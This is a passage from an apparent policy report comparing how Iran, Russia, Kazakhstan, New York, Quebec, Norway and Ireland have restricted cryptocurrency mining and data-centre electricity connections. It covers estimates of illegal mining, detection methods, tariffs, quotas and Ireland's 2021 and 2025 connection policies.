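| Tavanir, still running in March 2025 | 700,000 | 2,000 | 2.9 |
| Tavanir, internet outage of 2025 | 900,000 | 2,400 | 2.7 |
| Energy officials, in Particle.news | 427,000 | 1,400–2,000 | 3.3–4.7 |
| Parliament's research centre, end of 2025 | 670,000–770,000 | 1,040–1,150 | 1.3–1.5 |

Tavanir and the research centre roughly agree on the number of machines but disagree about the type. Tavanir's totals imply machines that draw about 3 kW, as modern ones do, while the research centre assumes old ones that draw half as much. An inventory of the seized machines, which the authorities presumably still have or have recently destroyed, could largely settle the question.

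Internet blackouts are a more direct test because miners cannot earn offline, so a national blackout works like a brief and almost complete mining ban. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025) reports that electricity use fell by 2,400 MW during a blackout linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel, and that Tavanir attributed the drop to illegal mining. But a war and a blackout also close offices and workshops, so mining probably accounted for only part of the fall.

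The research centre studied a later internet blackout, in January 2026, and looked only at electricity use between 3 and 5 a.m., when few businesses are open. A week into the blackout, average use in those hours was about 930 MW lower than before. This is better evidence, although the drop would include any factory that had stopped its night shift and would miss miners who run their own gas generators or have satellite internet. Illegal mining of around 1,000 MW at the start of 2026 seems more likely than 2,000 MW.

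The research centre also found that Iran's hashrate dropped from 10 EH/s to about 2 EH/s after the war of early 2026. With the old machines it assumes, 2 EH/s needs only about 200 MW. Yet in October Allahdad still gave a figure of more than 2,000 MW, close to Tavanir's figures from March and July 2025. Either mining had recovered very quickly or Tavanir was repeating an old estimate. If the fall in hashrate was real, the war reduced mining far more than six years of raids had.

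Some official claims are wrong. In 2025 an Iranian official said that mining one bitcoin on old machines could take a million kWh, as much as 440 households use in a year. During the debate on the 2026 bill, a member of parliament said that mining equipment uses as much power in an hour as 440 Tehran homes, apparently garbling the same comparison. One modern machine uses about as much power as 12 households.

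Even at the lower estimate, mining matters to a grid that is short of power. According to the research centre, it accounted for 14% of the energy that Iran's grid failed to supply over the four hot months, and eliminating it would have raised the share of summer hours with no shortage from 5.2% to 33.6%. The benefit would have been smaller at the worst moments, with the share of hours with a shortage of more than 10,000 MW falling from 17.9% to 12.3%.

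The fuel also cost far more than the coins were worth. The research centre valued the fuel at $1.5 billion a year. At 10 EH/s, Iranian miners would have earned about 1,600 bitcoins a year, worth about $110 million at $70,000 each. Iran was therefore burning about $13 of fuel for every dollar of bitcoin, unless miners were hiding much of their hashrate behind foreign proxies.

### How inspectors find the machines

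Mining creates a steady electricity load, which is even more noticeable in a home than at a large mine. In Russia, power suppliers look for this pattern and pass the data to the tax service and prosecutors. Investment adviser Rufat Abyasov said that a steady load in an apartment is so distinctive that nobody needs to search for it, according to Парламентская газета's *В Центробанке призвали не заниматься домашним майнингом криптовалют* (2026).

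Load patterns are less useful for detecting mining in a factory that runs all night, and they don't help at all if the power never passes through a meter. Particle.news reports that some Iranian miners use forged industrial meters and move soon after a raid. A national programme in Iran found about 3,000 MW of unmetered consumption, some of it from mining. Tavanir has installed 7.5 million smart meters and wants 9 million by March 2027. The research centre warns that comparing customers' bills is not enough. It recommends that officials also compare electricity use with internet traffic and factory output, and examine how much power each generating plant reports using for itself.

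That last check is needed because some of the illegal mining takes place inside power plants. Russia's antimonopoly service has a similar worry. It has drafted a rule to stop companies that generate or transmit electricity from running mining sites, which would close a loophole that let miners pass their costs on to ordinary customers, according to RuNews24.ru's *Конец нелегальному майнингу* (2026). A ban that relies on power companies to find miners is weak where those companies or their staff are doing the mining.

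Inspectors also rely on physical signs. In Iran these include security cameras on an abandoned building, fires and unexplained drops in voltage. In July 2025 officials found 108 machines in a disused factory near Ahvaz, where neighbours had been complaining about their power supply. Russian grid companies send their own security staff on inspections with the police. On one inspection in the Vladimir region, they found illicit mining worth 3.7 million roubles (about $47,000), according to Интерфакс-Россия's *Владимирские энергетики выявили "серый" майнинг на 3,7 млн руб* (2026).

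Tavanir also pays for tips, with rewards of up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300 in 2025). The rate is about $20 per machine, according to Protos' *Iran is offering $20 bounty to snitch on illegal crypto miners*. Someone who reports 100 machines would get about $2,000. If they are newer machines on the farm tariff, the owner makes that much in less than a week and can easily pay a neighbour more than the reward to keep quiet.

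All these methods count only what inspectors found, which is a poor measure of how much mining exists. Seizures can rise because of more mining, more inspectors or better meters.

### Kazakhstan and Russia

Kazakhstan's miners came largely from China. The country's share of world hashrate more than doubled in the summer of 2021, partly because the Chinese shutdown had shrunk the world total. Kazakhstan's own hashrate rose by roughly a third, from about 16 EH/s to 22 EH/s. By January 2022 its share had slipped because the world total had recovered strongly, but its hashrate had risen to about 25 EH/s. Mining there was therefore probably still growing when the government cut off miners' power early that year, at first for a week. Cutting off power is much easier at one large site, such as the 180 MW one that Bitmain agreed to supply, than at 17,000 small ones.

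Russia has banned mining region by region. The first bans took effect in 2025, and by June 2026 ten regions had a complete ban until 15 March 2031, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). BFM.ru's *В Московском регионе и части Курской области запретят майнинг на шесть лет* (2026) lists Buryatia, the south of the Irkutsk region, Chechnya and Dagestan among the restricted areas. On 15 August 2026 the government also banned mining in Moscow, the surrounding region and parts of the Kursk region until the end of 2032.

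Russia banned mining in some regions before it had specific penalties for it, and lawmakers were still adopting those penalties in late August 2026, according to Abyasov. Until they apply, the authorities can punish an illegal connection or unmetered use, recover the losses and seize the equipment. But they can do little about somebody in a banned region who mines at home and pays the full bill.

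Russia's regional bans are meant to relieve particular grids, so a miner who moves from Dagestan to a region with spare power has done what the government wanted. The bans may therefore be working even though Russia is still the second-largest mining country. Measuring how much power they have freed would require electricity records from the banned regions.

### Would licences and higher prices work better?

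Supporters of licensing argue that the right electricity price can replace inspections. The Iranian research centre found that mining is unprofitable at the household tariffs of 2026, though it can be profitable at the farm, commercial, industrial and public ones. Officials therefore don't need to look for miners among households that pay their bills. If every customer paid more than 5 cents, neither machine in the first table would be worth running. Licensed mines also have a known address and load, so a grid operator can switch them off first in a shortage.

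The main objection to raising tariffs is that it would not affect miners who bypass the meter. Raising the Iranian farm tariff to 5 cents would also multiply every farmer's bill by at least 25 to drive out the minority of customers who are miners posing as farmers, which would be politically dangerous for most governments.

Offering licensed miners cheaper power avoids the harm to farmers but faces the same enforcement problem as a ban. If Iran charged them 4 cents, a newer machine would make a legal profit of $0.46 a day, compared with $3.20 on the farm tariff, a difference of about $1,000 a year. With an 11% chance of seizure, the penalty would have to be about $8,700 per machine to make the licence the better deal. Penalties under the 2026 bill could reach that level, but only if courts value the power at close to the export price and collect the money.

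Licensing therefore needs credible enforcement almost as much as prohibition does. Iran's experience since 2019 is poor evidence against licensing in general, because the government charged licensed miners so much for electricity that they could hardly make a profit. Meters are the better place to start, because without them a government can neither charge miners the full price nor find the ones who break a ban.

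## How did Canada, New York and Norway restrict cryptocurrency mining?

Canadian and American utilities meter nearly all their customers and know which ones are large, so they can restrict mining without raids or paid informers. Their difficulty is legal, because a utility normally has to serve anyone who pays and needs a regulator's approval to treat one kind of customer differently. Governments there have therefore restricted mining through tariffs, connection rules and permits, and have mostly let existing mining operations continue.

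### Plattsburgh's moratorium and the tariff that came with it

On 15 March 2018 the council of Plattsburgh, a city of almost 20,000 people in northern New York, voted unanimously to refuse new commercial cryptocurrency mines for 18 months. It was the first American city to do so, according to Vice's *This City Just Passed the First Bitcoin Mining Ban in the US*. The council wanted time to write zoning and electricity rules, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bitcoin mining banned by New York town upset over soaring electricity bills* (2018).

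Miners had come for the hydropower. A dam on the St Lawrence River supplies the city with a fixed amount of very cheap electricity each month, and the city buys any more it needs from other plants at a higher price, Vice reported. It spread the extra cost over all its customers in proportion to their use. Two mines were using 10 to 15% of the city's electricity, according to American City & County's *Upstate New York city becomes first to place moratorium*, and the city exceeded its allotment in December 2017 and January 2018.

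Residents told the mayor that their bills had gone up by $100 or $200. Mining accounted for only a small part of that increase. In its *Order Approving Tariff Amendments with Modifications* (2018), the New York Public Service Commission estimated that the mines raised the average home's January bill by just over 6%, and Utility Dive put the increase at $10. The winter was also unusually cold, so homes with electric heating used far more power. That heating helped push the city over its allotment, so even the $10 figure depends on attributing the last and most expensive power the city bought to the mines.

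The moratorium could not bring bills down, because both mines were exempt. The tariff, called Rider A, was meant to do that. The state regulator approved it on the day of the council's vote, at the request of a group of 36 municipal utilities that included Plattsburgh's. Rider A set terms for "high density load". The regulator skipped the usual comment period because a single miner could do so much damage in a small town. In the village of Akron, for example, a proposed 5 MW mine would have raised the average household's bill by about 30%.

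Rider A applies to new and existing customers that draw more than 300 kW and use more than 250 kWh per square foot a year. At the time, the ordinary customer with the highest use per square foot, a packaging company, used about 150 kWh. Firms that qualify for the state's job-creation power programme, which normally requires at least 50 jobs per megawatt, are exempt. Other customers above the thresholds must pay for the extra power the utility buys for them, put down a deposit worth two months' bills, and pay in advance for any equipment the utility must add.

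The two mines had raised Plattsburgh's costs by over $200,000 in January. An 11 MW load running all month uses about 8,200 MWh, so a surcharge of roughly 2.4 cents per kWh would have covered the increase. The advance payment protects the town if a miner leaves. If a mine needs $1 million of new equipment, the utility refunds at most $100,000 for each full year of service. A miner who leaves after three years therefore gets back no more than $300,000, and the town's other customers do not have to pay the rest.

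Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, compared business electricity use in Plattsburgh with use in neighbouring Peru, New York. Use in Plattsburgh jumped by almost 150% in January 2018, when the Bitcoin price peaked, but soon after the moratorium it was again following the same pattern as use in Peru. The moratorium is unlikely to have caused this, since it let both mines continue. The Bitcoin price was falling and Rider A had made electricity more expensive, and either could have led miners to switch machines off. The comparison may not cover the two mines, because most of the consumption data come from investor-owned utilities and the city runs its own utility. The figures could instead be for the separate town of Plattsburgh, which surrounds the city.

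### How much did mining add to bills across Upstate New York?

Benetton and colleagues also estimated mining's effect on everyone in New York State outside New York City and Long Island. Because power prices and consumption affect each other, the researchers needed something that changes only miners' demand for electricity. They chose the price of Bitcoin, since miners run more machines when it rises. If local power prices rise and fall with the price of Bitcoin, mining is a plausible reason.

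The calculation has three steps:

1. They compared the Bitcoin price with monthly wholesale power prices in each community, allowing for temperature and for lasting differences between places. When Bitcoin was 10% dearer, power was about 1.4% dearer.
2. They estimated how customers respond to such a rise. If power costs 10% more, households use 0.7 to 2.8% less and small businesses 1.3 to 3.2% less, depending on how the model treats the weather and the timing of bills.
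3. They worked out what the power price would have been without mining and added up what customers lost by paying the higher one.

The average household paid an extra $88 a year and the average small business an extra $168, for totals of $204 million and $92 million. Local governments in mining towns collected almost $40 million more in revenue, which offset about 14% of these extra costs. Power producers' revenue rose by as much as $415 million, so much of the customers' extra spending went to producers and was not lost to the economy.

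These totals look too high. The average household in the state paid $107 a month for electricity, so $88 a year is nearly 7% of its bill. That is slightly more than the regulator's figure for Plattsburgh in one of its worst months, yet Benetton and colleagues found evidence of mining in only 15 Upstate communities. Mining does affect prices elsewhere on the grid, because the most expensive plant needed at any moment sets the wholesale price, and a little extra demand can raise it for everybody. But Bitcoin's price also peaked during a very cold winter. The researchers adjusted for temperature in several ways and got similar results. However, every community faces the same Bitcoin price, so the thousands of local observations contain only one Bitcoin price movement per month. A jump in fuel prices in one of those months could easily be mistaken for an effect of mining.

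A programme run by Ripple, a cryptocurrency company whose coin does not need mining, funded two of the three researchers. Plattsburgh's bills are better evidence that mining can raise local prices, though only for a small utility with a fixed supply of cheap power.

### Quebec's 300 MW quota

A regulator sets electricity prices in Quebec, so a new mine cannot push them up overnight, but it could cause a power shortage. Benetton and colleagues found signs of such shortages in inland China before the national ban, where prices were also fixed. After miners arrived in a city, investment in fixed assets fell by 19% a year and wages by 10%, probably because other businesses could not get the electricity they needed.

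In 2018 miners suddenly asked Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, for several thousand megawatts. On 14 June the utility applied to the energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, for special rules. The Régie provisionally suspended the processing of new requests and set a deterrent rate of 15 Canadian cents per kWh for unauthorised mining. According to *Cryptocurrency Mining*, by the law firm Langlois, existing customers who switched to mining or expanded their mining also had to pay this rate.

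In April 2019 a quota replaced the suspension. New miners could compete for a block of 300 MW at ordinary business rates (Régie de l'énergie, 2019). Hydro-Québec had wanted an auction, but the Régie chose a scoring system. Jobs, wages and investment per megawatt counted for 90 points out of 100, and reuse of waste heat for the other 10. Winners had to cut their consumption by 95% whenever Hydro-Québec asked, for up to 300 hours a year.

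Hydro-Québec awarded only 32.6 MW despite all those requests. Asking for power had required very little of miners, but winning bidders had to commit to jobs and investment, and Bitcoin's price was by then far below its peak. The original requests were evidently a poor measure of how much miners would build.

The Régie ruled in November 2021 that Hydro-Québec could offer the remaining 267.4 MW on a first-come, first-served basis. A year later, the utility had not opened applications, and it asked to withdraw the offer. The provincial government supported the request with a decree stating that reserving a block of power for a non-strategic industry put supplies to strategic ones at risk. Hydro-Québec added that the matter was urgent because it could not connect a miner and later call the connection a mistake. The Régie suspended the process in January 2023 (Régie de l’énergie, *Décision relative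 à la demande d’ordonnance de sauvegarde*, 2023) and cut the unused part of the block to zero that September. The table combines the 2019 figures with those in the September decision (Régie de l’énergie, 2023).

| Power set aside for mining in Quebec (MW) | April 2019 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro-Québec's earlier customers | 158 | 158 |
| Customers of municipal networks | 210 | 250.7 |
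| Block, awarded | 0 | 32.6 |
| Block, unused | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 668 | 441.3 |

Hydro-Québec also wanted to retire any part of the 32.6 MW that a miner gave up. The Régie refused, so a new miner can still take over an abandoned share.

### Why switching off at the peak did not save the miners

Bitfarms, a mining company, argued that miners were unusually good customers for a cold province because they switch off on winter days, when home heating pushes Quebec's demand to its peak. Hydro-Québec's *Usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2024) largely supports this. In the winter of 2022–23, Hydro-Québec's mining customers reduced their load 16 times, for a total of 89 hours. They cut 74 to 80 MW each time except early on 4 February, when they cut only 42 MW. Miners on municipal networks cut about 150 MW over 67 hours. On the evening of 3 February, when short-term power cost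 more than C$300 per MWh, the two groups together saved the utility roughly C$75,000 an hour.

The Régie agreed that the block would have little effect on peak demand, but by then Quebec was also running short of energy over the whole year. A mine that is off for 300 hours a year still runs for the other 8,460, so the unused 267.4 MW would have needed about 2,300 GWh a year. When the Régie first set the block at 300 MW, forecasts showed a surplus of 6,000 to 7,000 GWh for 2026, but by 2023 that surplus had practically disappeared.

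The Cree First Nation of Waswanipi proposed, as a compromise, reserving 100 MW for projects that reused at least half of their heat, created one job per megawatt and had majority local funding. One such project would have heated greenhouses. The Régie turned this down because mining produces heat constantly, whether or not the plants need it, and greenhouse growers already had a cheaper electricity rate.

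In Quebec, any project of 5 MW or more needs the economy minister's permission, and Hydro-Québec told the Régie that a mine with permission would pay the deterrent rate. Quebec does not formally ban new mines, but these conditions amount to a moratorium on large ones. According to Hydro-Québec (2023), the number of its mining customers with at least 5 MW rose from two in 2017 to six in 2018, then changed little, reaching seven in 2022.

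The utility now wants existing miners to pay more as well. Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) proposes an average of 19.5 Canadian cents (roughly 14 US cents) per kWh, phased in over three years for current customers. That is about three times what large customers usually pay. At the Bitcoin price used in the Iranian example, even a machine twice as efficient as the newer one there would break even at only 9.2 US cents per kWh. Hydro-Québec expects mining, which uses about 115 MW, not to grow before 2035, but most of it seems more likely to close at the proposed rate. The rate case was still open in August 2026, when AQCIE-CIFQ (2026), a group representing industrial power users, submitted evidence.

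### Other provinces, New York State and Norway

Hydro-Québec argued in 2023 that it had to act partly because BC Hydro, NB Power and Manitoba Hydro had recently suspended mining projects, and it expected the miners they turned away to look to Quebec. Such displacement gives each utility a reason to follow its neighbours in restricting mining. However, Hydro-Québec had an interest in making demand look strong, and few miners had sought power from its own block when it was open.

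British Columbia's pause was initially set for 18 months, and Conifex, a forestry company, challenged it in court. According to Hydro-Québec's *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026), the province is reserving 300 MW for AI data centres from 2026 and 100 MW for other data centres. Companies bid for the power at auction, but miners may not take part. Manitoba and Ontario went on to pause data centres while they decide how to treat them.

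New York State's law of November 2022 was much narrower. For two years, the state could not issue or renew air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied cryptocurrency mines directly. Some miners had bought such plants. Benetton and colleagues quote the finance chief of the company that owned the Greenidge plant as saying that it sold the power or mined with it, depending on which paid better at the time.

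The law did not affect mines that bought their electricity from the grid, like those in Plattsburgh, or plants whose existing permits outlasted the two years. If the purpose was to cut emissions, this was a large gap, because a miner on the grid can keep a fossil-fuel plant running without owning it, as happened during the American mining boom after China's ban. But the law did cover miners who own power plants, which a tariff like Rider A cannot do because those miners do not need a utility.

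Norway's government planned a temporary ban on new cryptocurrency mining centres in 2025. Another kind of computing site had already limited a manufacturer's growth there. In 2023 Nammo, an ammunition maker two hours north of Oslo, could not expand production for the war in Ukraine because a data centre for TikTok had taken the spare power. Benetton and colleagues report that the local utility said it served customers in the order they applied. A mining ban would not have helped Nammo, because the data centre stored videos and did not mine cryptocurrency.

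### Should a utility care what the power is for?

Supporters of restrictions aimed specifically at mining argue that mines employ few people and that their owners can move the machines at short notice, leaving other customers to pay for the power lines built for them. Mines' income depends on the Bitcoin price and drops whenever the network halves the reward for mining, which happens on a fixed schedule. A utility short of power would rather connect a factory that will still be there in 20 years.

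Miners reply that a utility should charge customers for the costs they cause and not judge their business. Rider A comes close to this. The regulator based it on the principle that a class of customers should bear the costs that it alone causes, and the thresholds cover any building, including a data centre, that uses enough power in a small enough space. Rules based on physical measurements are also harder to evade than rules based on use. Hydro-Québec worried that miners would split large projects into sites below 5 MW to avoid needing permission, although Bitfarms answered that all the projects under 5 MW totalled only 17 MW.

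Treating all new customers alike raises costs for other customers when power is scarce and rates are based on the average cost of supply. Hydro-Québec estimates that energy from new sources costs 12 Canadian cents per kWh, while its large customers pay about 6.5 cents. If miners had taken up the unused block at the ordinary rate, other customers would have had to cover a gap of more than C$100 million a year at 2026 costs. Connecting customers in order of application then favors miners, who can apply quickly because they need little more than a building and a power line.

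Charging the full cost of new supply would remove that subsidy without singling anyone out. Hydro-Québec uses this reasoning to justify its proposed rate of 13 cents for large data centres, which consists of 12 cents for energy and about 2 for capacity at the winter peak (the figures are rounded). Miners who switch off at the peak avoid most of the capacity cost, so by the same reasoning they should pay about 12 cents. The proposed rate for miners is 19.5 cents, roughly 7 cents above that cost. Hydro-Québec says the rate also reflects mining's "limited economic benefits".

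Patriquin (2026), in *Quebec shut the door on crypto*, contrasts this with Hydro-Québec's welcome of AI. The utility expects demand from data centres to grow from about 200 MW to about 1,000 MW by 2035, a far larger increase than the unused mining block would have created. It defends treating the two industries differently by saying that data-centre demand is arriving less suddenly and that the government controls it by choosing which projects to connect.

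British Columbia's auction raises the same issue. Excluding miners makes a difference only if they would sometimes outbid AI companies. In that case, the province accepts less money for the power in return for customers that the government considers more useful or more likely to stay. Requiring a large deposit would deal with the risk that miners leave. Usefulness is a political judgement, and a minister who has to answer for it is better placed to make it than a utility.

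## What did Ireland's limits on data-centre connections achieve?

Ireland's electricity regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), restricted new data centres in November 2021 without declaring a halt. EirGrid, the national grid operator, then stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin. But data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, because companies with existing connection agreements kept using more of the capacity they had already been granted.

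### How Dublin's grid filled up

Dublin could take so many data centres because Ireland had built several high-voltage lines into and around the city in the 1970s and 1980s, including two from Moneypoint, a power station on the west coast. According to EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), those lines allowed Ireland to contract 2 GW of data centres, mostly in greater Dublin, without much new construction. For comparison, peak demand for the whole island, including Northern Ireland, is about 7.5 GW.

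The spare capacity ran out. RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported in early 2022 that EirGrid had issued seven amber alerts, which warn of power supply problems, in a recent 12-month period. The CRU found that data-centre applications had taken almost all the capacity at the Castlebaggot substation in west Dublin, according to The Irish Times (2026). Some politicians fear that new housing will suffer, but ESB Networks, which runs the local lines, told RTÉ that capacity limits were not causing any backlog of new homes in South Dublin.

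A grid with this many data centres is also harder to keep stable. When a fault disturbs the voltage, most Irish data centres switch to their own backup supply almost at once, even if they are far from the fault. Demand drops suddenly, so power stations produce more than customers use. Ireland has only direct-current links to other countries, so it has no large neighbouring system to absorb the sudden surplus.

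Dublin has a further problem with short circuits. Nearby generators all feed current into a short circuit, and the circuit breakers must be able to interrupt the total. Potential short-circuit currents in Dublin are already so high that EirGrid cannot connect more generators to the 220 kV and 110 kV networks there. A developer who builds a power plant beside a Dublin data centre would therefore make this problem worse.

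### A moratorium in all but name

The CRU put three proposals out to consultation in June 2021, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The CRU's 3 Criteria for the Connection of Data Centres*. On 23 November it issued a direction to the grid operators, numbered CRU/21/124, on EirGrid's advice. It decided against a moratorium but reserved the right to impose one later, as Data Centre Review's *CRU issues new criteria for data centre grid connection applications* (2021) reported. The direction applied only to unsigned contracts. Capacity Media listed four things that the operators had to assess:

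- whether the site is in a constrained part of the grid
- whether the applicant can bring on-site generation that the operator can call on when needed
- whether the site's demand is flexible
- whether it can cut its consumption on request.

An applicant who did well on all four criteria still had no right to a connection. The operator could make an offer only if the connection was "consistent with the needs of the electricity system", according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, an article by the law firm William Fry on Mondaq.

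Location was the hardest criterion to meet, because developers could buy a generator but not remove a bottleneck in the national grid. EirGrid treated the greater Dublin area as constrained. Just before Christmas 2021, it began telling data-centre companies that it would not connect new sites there until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. EirGrid would consider applications elsewhere in the country case by case.

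William Fry's lawyers call the result a de facto moratorium. The CRU held that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy, which supported data centres. Because the limits were not called a moratorium, the government could keep inviting investment while EirGrid turned applicants away, and developers had no end date or list of places where they could build. Developers could still get planning permission but then had to apply separately for a connection, as a minister's department reminded parliament in Oireachtas (2024).

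### Why electricity use kept rising

The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, identifies data centres among the country's electricity customers and adds up their metered use.

| Year | Data centres' use (GWh) | Increase on previous year (GWh) | Share of national electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | – | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 242 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 280 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 420 | 8% |
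| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

Between 2021 and 2025, data centres accounted for 81% of the growth in Irish electricity use. The exempted projects made this possible. Companies usually sign connection agreements for far more power than they need in the first years, then add buildings and servers. The unused entitlement is large:

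- Contracted power: about 2,000 MW.
- Average use in 2025: 7,663 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 875 MW.
- Contracted but unused: about 1,125 MW.

The unused capacity is therefore larger than the current average draw of all Irish data centres. William Fry's *Ireland's Data Centre Connections* reports that about 1,150 MW of data centres were operating in Dublin in mid-2025. This suggests that some 850 MW of the unused capacity belongs to sites that companies have yet to finish or switch on, and the rest is spare capacity at operating sites. The split is rough because the 1,150 MW excludes data centres elsewhere in Ireland.

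Not all of the gap will turn into consumption, because no data centre runs at its contracted maximum all year. EirGrid forecasts that, under the contracts already signed, data centres will use 14,600 GWh in 2034, according to the CRU. That is an average of 1,667 MW, or 83% of the contracted power. Consumption will reach 14,600 GWh in about ten years if it keeps rising by 690 GWh a year, as it did in 2025. The forecast may be too high. It put use in 2025 at 9,400 GWh, 23% more than the CSO measured, though the two figures may not cover the same sites.

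Growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in both 2024 and 2025, though the absolute increases in those two years were still larger than in any year before 2021. The connection limits may have contributed to the slowdown, but they can't explain much of it, because companies with old contracts were free to expand and still had plenty of unused capacity. The limits held the contracted total near 2 GW, which will have its main effect in the 2030s, when companies have used up their existing contracts.

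### Gas plants and sites outside Dublin

Under EirGrid's 2020 policy, a developer in a constrained area could offer on-site generation to strengthen an application, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The 2021 direction made on-site generation one of the tests for applications, and the December 2025 policy made generation or storage compulsory for nearly all new data centres.

Bringing its own power plant lets a data centre avoid adding to a shortage of generation, but doesn't fix a shortage of power lines. It also shifts demand to the gas network, because gas is the obvious choice for a developer who must be able to produce power at any hour. EirGrid now asks applicants who plan to burn gas for evidence of a gas connection contract. A data centre that never joined the grid would probably also be missing from the CSO's metered figures, so data centres' official share of electricity use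 could level off while the industry's energy use kept rising.

Other developers looked outside Dublin, a form of leakage within one country. An American company chose County Mayo, in the west, for a data centre because of the electricity constraints around the capital, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026). The project lost its planning permission on climate grounds in September 2026.

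A €1.6 billion project near Ennis, County Clare, did better. The national planning body approved its six data halls in 2024, but opponents challenged the approval in court. The case ended only when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, as The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026) reported that October.

Data centres that move west also strain the grid there. Galway and Limerick cities each have a peak demand of 100 to 150 MW, so a single large data centre can nearly double local load. According to an official paper cited by Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament, large data centres would "very likely create a constrained region wherever they seek to connect".

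It is much less clear how much investment Ireland lost to other countries. When EirGrid surveyed the market at the CRU's request, it found interest in a further 6 GW of data centres, three times the amount already contracted. But expressing interest takes a company little effort, and the same company may enquire in several countries. In Quebec, miners asked for several thousand megawatts and ended up with 32.6 MW. The 6 GW shows that companies still want to build in Ireland, but it doesn't measure how many data centres the 2021 direction drove away. A proper estimate would need a list of refused projects and what became of each.

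### The policy of December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction with a new policy, CRU/2025236, which applies only to data centres. Applications that EirGrid was already processing stay under the 2021 criteria. The rules depend on the maximum power that a site may import:

| Maximum import | Generation or storage required |
|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None, but the grid operator still checks the location |
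| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | The site's own generator, large enough to cover its maximum import |
| 10 MVA or more | New generation or storage, on site or nearby, with its own connection and meter, large enough to cover the maximum import |

A company may not split a large project into small ones to qualify for a lower class. The generators must sell into the wholesale market, so they add to the national supply and earn their owners some income. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) adds that a data centre may not start up or increase its demand until the matching generation is ready.

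Data centres must also cover at least 80% of their annual demand with renewable electricity from new projects in the Republic of Ireland. Output from projects that receive support under the state's existing schemes does not count. Data centres have six years after connecting to reach 80%. If one misses the target in the seventh year, EirGrid can reduce its maximum import to the level that its renewables support, or end the agreement.

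The location test remains, but EirGrid must now examine each site individually and publish where capacity exists. One of the 2021 tests has been dropped. According to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), a data centre that meets the generation requirement no longer has to accept mandatory demand curtailment, in which the operator orders a customer to use less electricity to prevent a blackout. In exchange, its generators must be free to run at any time except during maintenance.

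### A 100 MVA data centre under the new rules

Suppose a company wants to connect a 100 MVA data centre, which would draw about 100 MW around the clock.

A company planning a large data centre cannot build it in Dublin. The new policy requires the company to bring a generator, and Dublin's grid cannot take another because of the short-circuit problem. EirGrid considers the whole region "fully constrained", so the de facto moratorium there continues. The company could try Galway, Limerick or Cork, where EirGrid estimates that there may be room for 50 to 100 MW each, but one large project could use up all the room in a city. Other work at many of the substations will also probably prevent new connections until the mid-2030s.

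**Grid tests.** EirGrid would then model the site in detail. If the project overloaded any piece of equipment by more than 1 MW, the area would count as constrained and the application would end, according to EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026). Planned upgrades would help only if EirGrid expected to finish them within three years. The applicant's own power plant couldn't fix an overload that occurs in normal operation, because the plant would have to run all the time, whatever the market price.

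The rules count only part of a backup power plant's capacity, because every plant is sometimes out of service. In EirGrid's example, a 30 MVA data centre needs about 34.8 MW of backup generation. At the same ratio, a 100 MVA data centre needs 116 MW, less a credit for its renewables. Batteries can provide the backup in principle, but recharging them adds to the site's demand on the grid. EirGrid gives the example of a 100 MW data centre with 300 MW of storage, which could draw 400 MW while the batteries recharge and would therefore find it much harder to pass the location test.

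**Renewables.** The data centre would use 876 GWh a year, so it needs 701 GWh from new renewable projects. EirGrid assumes that a wind farm produces 40% of its theoretical maximum over a year and a solar farm 20%, figures it calls very optimistic:

- Wind: 701 GWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 40%) = 200 MW.
- Solar: 701 GWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 20%) = 400 MW.

The grid cannot always use everything that renewables produce. If EirGrid had to turn down 7% of the solar output, the company would need 430 MW of solar capacity. It could combine wind and solar farms, or pay other firms to build them. Because the rule compares annual totals, the data centre can still run on gas on a windless night.

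A data centre can expect a connection offer in about seven and a half months if the associated power projects already have their own offers. If those projects have only just applied, it can take 18 months. Before accepting the offer, the company also needs planning permission that is clear of any court challenge, which can take two years, as the Ennis case shows. A site that connected at the start of 2035 would first have to meet the 80% rule in 2041.

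### Too generous or too strict?

Three environmental groups, Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, are asking the High Court to overturn the policy. They argue that it breaches Ireland's climate law and several European rules by locking the country into gas. They object mainly to the six years in which data centres may rely on fossil fuels and to the 80% target, which leaves out electricity from backup generators, according to ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026).

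At the hearing that November, the CRU's lawyers answered that its primary role is to protect the security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). Friends of the Earth Ireland's *CRU decision risks putting Ireland back in climate laggard territory* (2025) reports that the CRU had already contended in its decision that climate law gives it no extra duty to require emission cuts. Lynn Boylan, who opposes the policy, argues in *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable* that a later Supreme Court judgment has undercut that position. Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, told The Irish Times (2026) that the 80% rule is a step change, but that the six-year allowance could mean significant fossil-fuel use in the short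 term.

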